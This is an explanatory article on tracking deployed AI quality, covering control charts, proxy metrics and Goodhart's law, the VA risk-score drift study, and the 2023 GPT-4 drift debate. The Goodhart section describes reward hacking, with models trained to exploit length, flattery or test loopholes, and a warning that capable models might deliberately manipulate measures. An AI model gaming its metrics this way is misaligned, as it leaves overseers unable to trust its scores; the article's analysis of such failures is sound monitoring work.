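# Tracking AI output quality over time: detecting decline, choosing metrics, and systems that learn to satisfy the metric

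## What a quality trendline is and how it can mislead

A quality trendline plots a deployed AI system's quality score over time. A company that runs a customer-service chatbot might have staff grade a sample of answers every week and plot the share that pass. A hospital might compare a model's predictions with what later happened to the patients. Other teams plot how many coding tasks a model completes well enough to pass automatic tests, how often users click a thumbs-up button, or the average mark from a judge model, which is a language model that scores another system's outputs. AI systems can get worse without crashing or printing an error message, so their operators watch these lines. When one falls, they may investigate, retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

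Nearly all such scores are proxy metrics, measurable stand-ins for the quality that people care about. For example, developers can count a chatbot's thumbs-up ratings, but they can't directly measure how much good its answers did. The trendline can fall when the system works as well as before, or stay level while the system gets worse. It can also rise because training has taught the system to produce whatever earns the score. Factories have long had to tell real changes from chance, and statisticians solved much of that problem between the 1920s and the 1950s. The study of scores that lose their meaning once people pursue them is newer, with roots in monetary policy and university audits.

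### What moves the line

Suppose a system f receives an input x and returns an output f(x). Let y be the correct answer or the eventual outcome, and let m be the instrument that turns all this into a score. The expected score in week t is then:

average of mₜ(x, fₜ(x), y), for inputs x from Pₜ(x) and answers y from Pₜ(y | x)

Pₜ(x) is the mix of inputs that week, and Pₜ(y | x) is the relation between inputs and correct answers. Four items have the subscript t, and a change in any of them can move the trendline.

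Changes in the inputs are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a chatbot passes on 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. If a third of the questions are hard, its overall pass rate is 80%. If the hard share grows to 40%, the rate drops to 78%, even though the chatbot answers both kinds as well as before. If half the questions were hard, the rate would fall to 76% even if the chatbot had improved by one percentage point on both kinds. Statisticians call a change in the mix of inputs data drift or covariate shift. A team can spot it by scoring each segment of the traffic separately.

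Engineers change the system when they swap the model, edit its instructions or move it to different hardware. A drop in quality caused by such a change is called a regression, and most teams draw trendlines mainly to catch regressions.

Concept drift occurs when the correct answers to the same inputs change while everything else stays the same. For example, a chatbot that gives the same reply to a question about a tax threshold can be right in March and wrong in April because the threshold has changed. The way quality is measured can also change. A new grader may be stricter, a team may rewrite its marking guide, or a judge model may begin to score differently, which is called judge drift.

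A model's inputs can change without a decline in its measured performance. *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) lists changes in populations, measurements, outcome rates and medical practices as the usual causes of drift. It follows a model at an Amsterdam hospital that predicts whether an emergency patient's blood culture will come back positive, so that doctors can skip needless ones. From October 2021 to September 2022, the model ran in the background, hidden from physicians, over 3,035 patient visits. Each month the team computed several scores, including the AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The AUC averaged 0.78 and stayed within its control limits all year. But the share of patients admitted to hospital fell outside its limits, probably because the hospital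 was relaxing its COVID-19 rules and patients were arriving less ill. Monitoring only the inputs would have triggered an alert even though the model's measured performance had held up.

### False alarms and detection delay

Chance moves the line too, because each score comes from a limited sample. If a team grades 400 randomly chosen outputs each week and 80% pass in the long run, the standard error, or typical chance error in one week's figure, is √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/400) = 0.02, or 2 points. The pass rate will land between 78% and 82% in about two weeks out of three. Even when quality hasn't changed, it will drop by three points or more from one week to the next about one week in seven.

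So the team needs a rule for when to act. An alert when nothing has changed is a false alarm, and the time between a real change and the alert is the detection delay. Statisticians express both through the average run length, the average number of samples before a chart signals. *Using ARL (Average Run Length) to determine the performance*, a guide from the statistics software maker JMP, says this average should be as high as possible while the process is steady and as low as possible once it has shifted.

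Walter Shewhart drew the first control charts in the 1920s, while working for the Bell telephone companies, to tell when a manufacturing process had changed. His chart has a centre line at the process's normal mean μ and limits three standard errors (σ) to either side. It signals in week t if the score xₜ falls outside them:

xₜ < μ − 3σ or xₜ > μ + 3σ

For the team in the example, the limits are 74% and 86%. While nothing changes, a week's score has a 0.0027 probability of falling outside them. That is an average of one false alarm every 370 weeks, or about seven years.

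The 74% threshold is slow to detect a small decline. If the true pass rate falls by two points, to 78%, and stays there, a week's score drops below 74% only when chance lowers it by another four points, or two standard errors. That happens in about 2.3% of weeks, so the average wait for a score below 74% is 44 weeks.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is much quicker at this. The textbook *Elements Of Applied Probability For Engineering, Mathematics And Systems Science* traces it to a 1954 proposal by the statistician E. S. Page. A Shewhart chart judges each week by itself, whereas a CUSUM adds up the shortfalls. To watch for a decline, the team starts at S₀ = 0 and computes each week:

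Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + (μ − xₜ)/σ − k), with a signal when Sₜ > h

The allowance k is a small amount that the team subtracts from the shortfall each week so that ordinary variation doesn't accumulate. The threshold h is the largest accumulated shortfall the team will tolerate. A second sum, run in the opposite direction, detects rises. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5 standard errors, which in the example are 1 point and 10 points.

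Suppose that after the fall the weekly scores run 78, 77, 79, 78, 76, 79, 77, 77. None comes near 74%, so the Shewhart chart gives no signal. The shortfalls from 80, less the allowance, are 1, 2, 0, 1, 3, 0, 2 and 2 points. Their running total reaches 9 in the seventh week and 11 in the eighth, past the threshold. On average, a two-point fall adds one point a week after the allowance, so by simple arithmetic the wait would be about ten weeks.

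Published tables support both figures. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* computes the average run lengths below, converted here to points for the 400-output example.

| Lasting fall in pass rate | In standard errors | Shewhart chart, average weeks to signal | CUSUM (k = 0.5, h = 5), average weeks to signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 0 | 370.40 | 465.44 |
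| 1 point | 0.5 | 155.22 | 38.00 |
| 2 points | 1 | 43.89 | 10.38 |
| 4 points | 2 | 6.30 | 4.01 |
| 6 points | 3 | 2.00 | 2.57 |

For the two-point fall, JMP gives 43.96 instead of 43.89. Ignoring the tiny chance of a score above the upper limit gives the same 43.96. Both sources hold the standard error constant, but it is 2.07 points at a pass rate of 78%, so the true wait may differ by a few weeks. The Shewhart chart detects sudden large falls slightly faster, and many factories run both charts side by side.

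If the amount of grading is fixed, a team that wants quicker detection must usually accept more false alarms. Narrowing the Shewhart limits to two standard errors, 76% and 84%, would detect a two-point fall after about 6 weeks instead of 44, but false alarms would come every 22 weeks instead of every 370. Lowering h on a CUSUM has the same effect, as does adding rules to a Shewhart chart, such as an alert after seven points in a row on one side of the centre line. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that such rules sharply shorten the time to a false alarm. According to *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides by Bourazas (2026), a CUSUM whose allowance is half the shift sought has the shortest average delay for that shift among all charts with the same false-alarm rate. To improve on that without more false alarms, the team must grade more outputs. Grading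 1,600 a week would halve the standard error, and a CUSUM would then detect the two-point fall in about four weeks.

Those numbers are better than a team should expect in practice, partly because they were calculated as if the team knew the normal pass rate exactly. If the team estimated the rate from four weeks of grading, the estimate could easily be a percentage point off. With the centre line a point too low, at 79%, the CUSUM takes an average of 38 weeks to detect the fall to 78%, instead of 10. If the line is a point too high, a steady system will set off a false alarm after 38 weeks on average.

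False alarms also become more frequent as charts are added. A dashboard with 50 independent Shewhart charts, one for each segment, will produce a false alarm about every seven weeks.

Teams that run a significance test every day instead of using control charts fare worse. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a daily test at the usual 5% level will almost certainly raise false alarms within a year, about 18 on average, even if the model never changes. Farran's remedy is an e-process, a running measure of evidence that people can check at every step while the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set limit.

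The Amsterdam charts are good evidence against a collapse but weak evidence against a modest decline. They have only twelve monthly points. By the same arithmetic, if the model had worsened by one standard error in the first month and stayed there, a three-sigma chart would have had only about a one-in-four chance of signalling within the year. Each month had around 250 visits and perhaps 34 positive cultures, and the monthly AUC varied between 0.68 and 0.86. Schinkel and colleagues also calculated their control limits from the same months they were judging.

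### When a proxy deserves trust

A control chart can establish that a score has changed, but the change matters only if the score is a good proxy for output quality.

A valid proxy covers what matters. Automatic tests show whether a program gives the right results on the cases someone wrote down, but not whether a colleague could maintain it. The gap may be subtler. Farran notes that a model can become overconfident while the accuracy of its yes-or-no answers stays the same. Of the cases it gives a 95% probability, perhaps only 80% now turn out as predicted. A plot of accuracy stays flat, but a doctor who relies on the stated probabilities gets worse advice than before.

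The proxy must also change when quality changes. A test on which the system already scores 99% can show at most one more point of improvement. Small samples also hide changes in quality. With 50 graded outputs a week instead of 400, the standard error is 5.7 points, too large to distinguish a two-point fall from random variation.

The last condition, and the hardest for teams to check, is that the relation between proxy and quality has to hold over time. If experts carefully grade a few hundred outputs and confirm that the ones with more thumbs-up are better, that result applies only to the users, system and habits of that month. Central bankers learned this the hard way in the 1970s, and the lesson is now called Goodhart's law, after one of them.

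### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, who was an economist at the Bank of England, recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?* (1997) estimating, around 1970, how the amount of money in the British economy depended on incomes and interest rates. The relation looked stable for both a narrow measure of money and a broad one that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred the broad measure as its main gauge, and used the finding as one argument for lifting its direct controls on bank lending, which it did in 1971. Within two years broad money was growing far faster than the relation allowed, while the relation for narrow money held. Much the same happened in most developed countries, and the relation nearly always broke down worst for the measure the central bank had chosen.

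Goodhart made the observation in a joking footnote for a 1975 conference in Sydney. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his encyclopedia entry, gives the wording as "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once pressure is placed on it "for control purposes". He calls it a throwaway line based on limited observation. The British evidence is ambiguous, since critics blamed loose monetary policy, while Goodhart himself thought much of the explanation was that the end of controls had set banks competing for deposits. The entry also makes the less quoted point that those who set a target want to show success too, and may look away when they notice somebody manipulating the figures. A company that publishes its own quality scores has the same incentive.

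The best-known version of Goodhart's law is from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less it distinguishes between them.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that break the relation between a measure (M) and a goal (G).

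*Regressional Goodhart* occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for luck. If M = G + noise, the candidates with the highest M tend to have favourable noise as well as high G. Suppose the team in the example tries ten versions of its chatbot, all with a true pass rate of 80%, and keeps the one with the best weekly score. That score will average about 83%. In later weeks the chosen version will fall back to around 80%, and if the team has drawn its centre line at 83%, a CUSUM will signal a decline after about six weeks even though the system has not changed. This variant is mild, but it is unavoidable with an imperfect measure.

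*Extremal Goodhart* happens when pushing for high scores creates conditions where the earlier relation between score and quality no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge that works well in ordinary weather reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. Anyone who uses its readings to predict storm damage will be wrong about the most destructive storms.

In *causal Goodhart*, someone changes the measure, or something correlated with it, without affecting the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from AI. Length correlates with quality because informative answers tend to be long, so a model trained to predict human ratings may learn to use length as a clue. If it does, selecting answers by its predictions makes them longer without making them better.

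*Adversarial Goodhart* requires a second party with aims of its own. In the standard story, which may be a legend, British officials in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people began breeding cobras to collect it. In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set this variant aside because it judged the models in its experiments too weak to manipulate a measure deliberately, but it warned that more capable models might do so.

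How bad can it get? In the regressional case the answer turns on the shape of the errors. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal bell curve, the expected quality of an item with score M is

μ + (M − μ) × σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_E²)

where μ is the average quality, σ_G² the variance of true quality and σ_E² the variance of the error. When the variances are equal, half of any lead in the score is real. A higher score still means higher expected quality, however far one goes, and picking the top scorer remains sensible. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this reassurance depends on the bell curve. If huge errors are rare but not rare enough (in the paper's terms, if the error has a power-law tail thicker than that of the goal), then among the very top scores a higher M goes with a lower G. An automatic grader that occasionally gives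 full marks to nonsense could have errors of this kind. On a random sample of outputs such mistakes barely move the average, but a search for the highest-scoring output will tend to turn them up.

### Measures that inform and measures that train

All four mechanisms require someone or something to optimise for the measure. The danger grows as the optimisation gets stronger, and Manheim and Garrabrant expect it to be greatest in AI because AI can optimise so powerfully.

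The Amsterdam hospital's monthly AUC is at the harmless end of the range. It went to a few researchers, the model received no reward for it, and physicians never saw the predictions. A score like that can be noisy or incomplete, but the model it measures cannot exploit those flaws.

Each time a team keeps the prompt that scored best, it selects for the quirks of its grader along with quality. Choosing once among ten prompts does limited harm, but fifty rounds in a year against the same 400 test questions are closer to training, though the team may not think of it that way. Bonuses tied to the trendline have a similar effect by influencing the choices staff make.

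During training, a program scores the system's outputs and adjusts the system towards whatever scored well, many thousands of times over. If long answers, flattery or a loophole in the tests earn a higher score, training will strengthen them, even if no one intends any cheating. The score can then keep rising after true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall. When a trained system earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend, this is called reward hacking. It also makes the trendline useless as a warning, because training pushes up the same score that the trendline tracks.

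A common precaution is to keep a second measure whose errors are unrelated to those of the first. It gives a reliable estimate of quality as long as the team never uses it to choose or train anything.

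## A patient-risk score at the US Veterans Health Administration, 2016 to 2021

The Veterans Health Administration (VA), the largest health care system in the United States, ranks its primary care patients by how likely they are to die or be hospitalized in the next 90 days. The ranking, called the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, covers more than five million veterans, and the VA updates it every week. Staff use it to plan care for high-risk patients, and several VA offices use it in their quality statistics.

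Version 2.5 of the score is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight and turns the total into a probability. The VA set the weights using its 2016 records and deployed this version in January 2019. The last step converts each probability into a percentile from 0 to 99, so a score of 90 or more puts a patient in the top tenth by predicted risk. The score therefore flags about 10% of patients even if overall risk rises or falls.

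Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, retrospectively measured how this version performed from 2016 to 2021. They applied the original weights to patients' records each December from 2016 to 2020, then checked who had died or entered hospital by the following March. This produced 27,787,152 observations on 7,215,711 veterans. Three of the five data points are from before the VA deployed this version. The first is from the year whose records were used to set the weights, which usually makes a model look better than it is, but the next two years' results are almost identical.

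The study tracked six metrics, shown here for patients in the top tenth. The sensitivity and accuracy figures follow from the study's yearly classification rates.

| Metric | What it measures | 2016 scores | 2020 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged patients who died or entered hospital | 18.3% | 14.3% |
| True positive rate (sensitivity) | Share of patients who died or entered hospital whom the score had flagged | 48.4% | 48.0% |
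| False positive rate | Share of all other patients whom the score had flagged | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged patients who stayed alive and out of hospital | 97.8% | 98.3% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity | 26.6% | 22.0% |
| Accuracy | Share of all patients whom the score put on the right side of the line | 89.9% | 89.9% |

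To separate slow change from sudden shocks, the researchers compared the 2016 scores with those of 2018, before the pandemic, and the 2019 scores with those of 2020. They found no significant change between 2016 and 2018, but positive predictive value fell from 15.7% to 14.3% between 2019 and 2020. Over the whole study, it fell by 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.1). They estimated 18,288 additional false positives by multiplying the rise in the false positive rate by the number of patients who had neither outcome in the final year.

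Only three of the six metrics got worse, while one improved and two hardly changed. Kolla and colleagues still conclude that the score's performance deteriorated.

### Why the metrics disagree

Positive predictive value depends on more than the model:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / share flagged

Prevalence is the share of all patients who die or enter hospital within the 90 days. Multiplying it by sensitivity gives the share of all patients whom the score flags correctly, and dividing by the share flagged turns that into a success rate. The CAN score holds the share flagged at about 0.10, so only the other two numbers can change:

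2016: 0.484 × 3.76% / 0.10 = 18.2%

2020: 0.480 × 2.97% / 0.10 = 14.3%

Even if sensitivity had stayed at 48.4%, positive predictive value would have dropped to 14.4%. Almost all of the actual drop happened because fewer veterans died or were hospitalized.

A perfect score, one that ranked every future case in the top tenth, would have declined more on this metric. Its positive predictive value would have fallen almost eight points, from 37.6% in 2016 to 29.7% in 2020. The method that gives 18,288 additional false positives for the real score would give about 40,000 for the perfect one.

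The same drop in prevalence raised the negative predictive value, because a smaller share of the unflagged patients fell ill. Accuracy is of little use here, because a rule that flagged nobody would have been 97% accurate in 2020. The AUC, which the Amsterdam hospital charted, doesn't depend on prevalence, and it stayed stable at the VA. A team plotting AUC and a team plotting positive predictive value would have reached opposite conclusions about the same model, even with correct calculations.

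The yearly figures also make it harder to explain the change as a pandemic shock. The last two columns of the table below come from the study's classification rates and can differ from its headline figures by a tenth of a point.

| December scores | Died or entered hospital within 90 days | Average predicted risk | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.76% | 3.7% | 48.4% | 18.2% |
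| 2017 | 3.88% | 3.8% | 48.2% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.89% | 3.9% | 47.4% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.13% | 3.9% | 50.2% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 2.97% | 3.7% | 48.0% | 14.2% |

About two-thirds of the fall came between the 2018 and 2019 scores, which neither of the study's two shorter periods covers. Patients scored in December 2019 had until March 2020 to die or enter hospital, so the pandemic overlapped with only the last few weeks. The pandemic would have had to stop nearly all deaths and admissions for about 17 days to cut the 90-day total by a fifth, so the fall probably had another cause. Kolla and colleagues mention better data, new diagnostic criteria and a different mix of patients as general reasons why prevalence can change, but they don't establish which applied here.

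The score's performance may really have declined in the pandemic year. Sensitivity fell by 2.2 points between the 2019 and 2020 scores, equivalent to the score flagging 3,534 fewer at-risk veterans. The study's confidence interval for this change runs from a fall of 4.9 points to a rise of 0.3, but the researchers expected their intervals to be too wide because they used samples of the full data. With about 163,000 deaths and admissions in the final year, the chance error in sensitivity should be closer to a tenth of a point. The drop is therefore likely to be real, and it explains nearly half of that year's fall in positive predictive value. However, it only returned sensitivity to about its 2016 level.

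### Whether to call it a decline

The score ranked patients by risk about as well in 2020 as in 2016. In both years, a flagged veteran was about 4.8 times as likely as the average patient to die or be hospitalized.

However, a nurse who phoned 100 flagged patients in 2016 would have reached 18 who were going to be hospitalized or die, compared with 14 in 2020. If the calls are expensive, the VA might reasonably flag fewer people. Retraining the model would help only if the new version ranked patients better.

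People who relied on the underlying probabilities had more reason to complain. The average predicted risk for the 2020 scores was 3.7%, but only 3.0% of patients died or entered hospital, so the model overstated risk by about a quarter. Kolla and colleagues found the probabilities least reliable for the patients at highest predicted risk, where doctors' decisions matter most. Recalibration, which adjusts probabilities to match observed outcomes, could correct this, but the usual methods keep patients in the same order, so the same patients would be flagged.

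The study's account of the causes is less convincing. Nineteen of the model's inputs had shifted markedly by 2020, including office visits, telehealth use, hospital stays and several laboratory and vital-sign measurements. The researchers retrained the model on 2016 data without the inputs they had linked to drift, first leaving out all of them and then one type at a time. Neither approach reduced the drift on any metric. This is expected, because no choice of inputs can restore the missing hospital admissions. In the abstract, the researchers nonetheless call demographic, health care use and laboratory variables significant contributors to drift. They counted an input as a contributor if it had shifted a lot or carried a large weight in the formula, but neither is evidence that it caused the fall.

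### The palliative-care statistic

Several VA offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive palliative care, which relieves the symptoms of serious illness. Kolla and colleagues recreated a version of this statistic, the share of patients with a CAN score of 90 or more who had a palliative care visit during the year. It went from 2.89% in 2018 to 2.61% in 2019 and 2.76% in 2020. Over the same years, the share of false positives rose from 81.6% to 85.7% among all flagged patients, and from 61.2% to 69.1% among those with a palliative care visit. The researchers are concerned that the statistic becomes less reliable when fewer people in the "high-risk" group are truly at high risk.

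By their figures, about 6.1% of the flagged veterans who went on to die or enter hospital had received a palliative care visit in 2018, and 6.0% in 2020. Among the other flagged veterans, the figure was 2.2% in both years. The VA was treating both groups much as before, but the overall rate fell because the second group made up a larger share of flagged veterans. A manager who took the drop to mean that doctors were neglecting palliative care would have been misled.

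The term "false positive" can also overstate the score's error. A flagged veteran with advanced cancer who stays out of hospital for 91 days counts as a false positive but may still need palliative care.

### Waiting for the outcomes

Nobody can fully grade a CAN score until 90 days after the VA calculates it. A team charting the weekly scores would therefore get each week's results about 13 weeks late. If a CUSUM chart needed another ten weeks of results to detect a modest decline, the team would learn of the decline about 23 weeks after it began.

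A second problem with weekly charts is that their results overlap. A veteran who enters hospital on 1 March counts in the results for about 13 successive weekly scores, so neighbouring points on the chart share most of their data and tend to move together. Standard control limits assume independent samples, so using them here would raise too many false alarms. Kolla and colleagues avoided the overlap by taking one score per patient each December, but they might have missed a fault that began in January and ended in November.

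Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, calls the wait for outcomes a "blind period". Solozobov tested whether monitoring a model's inputs and predictions could detect changes during this period, using a public set of about 590,000 card transactions with artificial drift and simulated delays of 30 to 180 days. The combined checks caught every change that affected the inputs but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged, which no check on inputs alone can detect.

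Similarly, the VA model's average predicted risk was 3.9% in both December 2018 and December 2019. Its output gave no sign that deaths and admissions would soon be a fifth lower.

### When care prevents the predicted outcome

A risk score is supposed to prompt action, but when that action prevents hospital admissions, the score looks less accurate. Suppose the score flags 100 patients, 20 of whom would be admitted without extra care. A nurse visits all 100 and prevents 8 of the 20 admissions. The records now show 12 admissions among the 100 flagged patients, so measured precision (also called positive predictive value) has dropped from 20% to 12%. The model is as accurate as before, but the 8 patients whom the programme helped are counted as false positives.

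*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision-Making Workflows* (Amusa, Okunola and colleagues, 2026) describes a model deployed in San Diego that warns nurses of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospital deaths among sepsis patients were 17% lower after the model was introduced, although a before-and-after comparison can't prove that the alerts were responsible. The review also found that few published reports of deployments described any continuing monitoring.

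Kolla and colleagues did not adjust for treatment, but treatment is unlikely to explain much of the fall at the VA. If extra care for flagged patients had been the main cause, deaths and admissions should have dropped mostly among those patients. Between the 2018 and 2020 scores, deaths and admissions fell by about 23% among flagged patients and 25% among everyone else.

To measure its model's performance without the effect of treatment, a hospital could look only at patients who received ordinary care. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, examine when this works. Untreated patients tend to be those the model rated low-risk, and the group changes as doctors' trust in the model changes, so overall measures such as AUC can mislead. The researchers show that a hospital can ignore this problem if it compares outcomes among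 patients with the same predicted risk and one of two conditions holds.

One condition, conditional exchangeability, is that among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat is unrelated to what would have happened without treatment. This is plausible if staff decide by the score alone. If they also consider, say, whether a patient lives alone, the hospital can compare patients who match on that too, if its records include it.

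The alternative, time-constant selection bias, allows doctors to use information that is missing from the records. Take patients with a predicted risk of 30%, and suppose that 30% of them really would enter hospital without extra care. Doctors treat the frailest, so only 22% of the untreated ones do. The untreated figure is eight points too low, but it is still useful if the gap stays the same. Should the true risk rise to 35%, the untreated figure will rise to 27%, and the chart will show the correct five-point change. In symbols, for every predicted risk q and every time t,

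E[Y(0) | prediction = q] − E[Y(0) | prediction = q, untreated] = h(q)

where Y(0) is the outcome without extra treatment. The gap h may vary with q, but it must not vary with t.

This condition can fail just when the hospital needs it. If doctors notice that the model is getting worse, they may rely more on their own judgement and treat more of the frail patients it underrates. The gap might then widen from 8 points to 13, leaving the untreated figure at 22% while the true risk rises. When Feng and colleagues simulated a change in doctors' habits at the same time as a decline in the model, their chart's power to detect the decline fell by 30%. If doctors trusted the model so much that they treated nearly everyone above a certain predicted risk, hardly any untreated high-risk patients remained to learn from, and changes concentrated among such patients took much longer to detect.

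The researchers also tried their method, a form of CUSUM, on a model that predicted nausea after anaesthesia, using records of 2,434 surgical patients. The method raised an alarm in late 2020, and the chart suggested that the change had begun in May. The researchers had to assume that the first condition held, and they set the chart to accept a 20% chance of a false alarm.

When neither condition is safe to assume, the most dependable remedy is to assign treatment at random with known probabilities. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023) describe this method in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*. Each patient is then weighted by one divided by the probability of the treatment that patient received. If 20 of the 100 flagged patients in the example got ordinary care at random, about four would enter hospital. Each of those four counts five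 times, which recovers the true figure of 20 in 100. With so few patients the estimate would be very noisy, so a real hospital would need hundreds.

Withholding useful care from people at high risk is hard to justify, but often there isn't enough care for everyone anyway. Amusa and colleagues cite a hospital readmission model at Duke University, where staff could help only about a quarter of the patients it flagged. Choosing those patients by lottery would have given the hospital a fair comparison with little extra harm to patients.

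Without randomisation, a hospital can estimate each patient's chance of treatment from past records and use the same weights. It first needs to study how doctors respond to the model. Doctors also need to leave some patients of every kind untreated, which becomes less likely the more accurate the model is. The records need to contain everything relevant to both treatment and outcome, which the hospital can't verify from its data. The hospital can instead check whether the predicted probabilities are too extreme for any group of patients. This avoids the weights but still needs complete records if treatment isn't random. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, this check was consistently the best of the adjusted methods at detecting a decline. Randomisation sped up detection in some settings and slowed it in others. The unadjusted chart was sometimes the quickest, partly because measured precision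 dropped as soon as doctors began acting on the model.

### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general rule on which performance measures a manufacturer must track after selling an AI device, or how far those measures may fall. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that all medical devices are subject to general controls such as quality management and the reporting of adverse events. Some software that advises health professionals is outside the FDA's authority, provided that the professionals can review the basis for its recommendations.

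Reporting individual incidents is a poor way to find drift. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026) note in *AEGIS* that a gradual loss of performance doesn't count as a reportable event. If a commercial device drifted as the CAN score did, each new false positive would be a patient who stayed out of hospital, so nobody would have an incident to report.

Manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future modifications and how the company will test them. Once the plan is approved, they can update a model within it without a new application. The FDA issued final, nonbinding guidance on these plans in August 2025. In January 2025, it issued a broader draft on managing AI devices throughout their life, which MedTech Dive says also covers monitoring after deployment. That draft was still not final in October 2026. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to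 prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the next 12 months. Congress has ordered the FDA to report on whether it needs new legal powers to oversee performance after deployment.

European law is stricter on paper. The EU's Medical Devices Regulation requires manufacturers to carry out surveillance after a product goes on sale, and the AI Act adds continuous monitoring duties for high-risk systems. Manufacturers must satisfy both, but the AI Act is only partly in force and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026. Afdideh and colleagues point out that neither the American nor the European framework specifies which metrics should trigger an update or what level of performance is unacceptable. A company could therefore choose AUC or positive predictive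 value, and the VA's figures show how much that choice can matter.

The FDA is still working out how to do such monitoring. In December 2026 the nonprofit ECRI (2026) announced that the FDA had awarded it a contract to monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports that ECRI is looking for hospitals to help develop the evaluation framework. In the meantime, ECRI's Marcus Schabacker has urged hospitals buying such devices to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline.

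## GPT-4 in 2023 and later checks on whether a hosted model has changed

The VA knew that the formula behind its risk score had not changed between 2016 and 2020. A company that rents a language model through an API (an interface for outside programs) usually can't be sure the model has stayed the same, because the provider can change it at any time. When measured quality falls, the company has to work out whether the model changed or something else did.

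By the summer of 2023, many ChatGPT users were convinced that OpenAI had worsened GPT-4, then its best model. A July study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), appeared to prove them right. It compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and of the older GPT-3.5. The researchers could put the same questions to both versions because OpenAI offered dated copies of its models, known as snapshots. One test was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version of GPT-4 got 97.6% right and the June version got 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, and journalists asked in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber. The researchers later revised the paper, which now gives 84% for March and 51% for June.

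### Why the fall shrank

All 500 numbers in the original test were prime, so the right answer was always yes. Suppose a model is right about a share a of primes and a share b of composites (numbers that aren't prime). If a share w of the test numbers are prime, then:

accuracy = w × a + (1 − w) × b

A model that always answers "composite" has a = 0 and b = 1, so it scores 0% on primes alone and 50% on a set that is half composites. A model that always answers "prime" scores 100% and 50%. Switching from always answering "prime" to always answering "composite" would lower the score on the original test by 100 points and leave the score on a balanced test unchanged, although neither model does any arithmetic.

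In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argued that this was most of what had happened. They tested the same snapshots on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes above 30. The March GPT-4 almost always called them prime, and the June one almost always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched from composite to prime. They judged all four snapshots "equally awful" at the task.

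The revised study added composites but still found a 33-point fall. If half its numbers were composite and the answers on primes stayed about the same, its figures imply that GPT-4's accuracy on composites rose from about 70% to nearly 100%. The March snapshot must therefore have told some composites from primes. This seems to contradict the critics, Narayanan and Kapoor, but they had deliberately left out easy numbers such as 16,450 and 9,175, which the revised test included. About two-thirds of the composites between 1,000 and 20,000 are even or end in 5. A rule that called those composite and everything else prime would score about 84% on a balanced random sample, the same as the March GPT-4. The match may be a coincidence, but it means that a score of 84% is no evidence that GPT-4 was really testing whether numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell by 95 points, 33 points or roughly none,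 depending on which numbers are in the test.

The written reasoning doesn't settle the matter either. When asked whether 19,997 is prime, the March snapshot listed every prime up to 139 and said that none divides it, without showing the divisions. Narayanan and Kapoor thought it had only pretended to check. Chen and colleagues read eight of the March answers and found the logic mostly sound and the conclusion right in seven. They also quote an answer in which GPT-4 divided 4,323 by 3, got 1,441 and wrongly reported a remainder.

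### Changed behaviour or lost capability

Narayanan and Kapoor's broader objection was that the study measured behaviour (what a model does with a particular prompt), while readers took it to measure capability (what the model can do). They argued that a model gets its capabilities from pre-training, which takes months and which developers never repeat for the same model. Fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, mostly changes how the model behaves, and OpenAI did it regularly. This division is less clear today because, as *AgentProv* (2026) notes, developers now train models to use tools in dedicated stages after pre-training.

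A trendline with a fixed prompt tracks a model's accuracy with that prompt. Capability is closer to the highest accuracy the model could achieve with any prompt, so accuracy with the fixed prompt can collapse while capability stays the same. To demonstrate a loss of capability, a team would have to search for good prompts on both versions of the model, and even then it might miss the best one.

The clearest case is the programming test, in which the researchers gave GPT-4 fifty easy problems from LeetCode, a site that checks solutions automatically, and asked for code only. The share of answers that passed fell from 52% to 10% with the June snapshot, which had started putting three backticks before and after its code. Chat windows use these marks to display code neatly, but LeetCode's checker can't run a program that contains them. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that the study hadn't checked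 whether the code itself was correct, and so had penalized the model for formatting intended to be more helpful.

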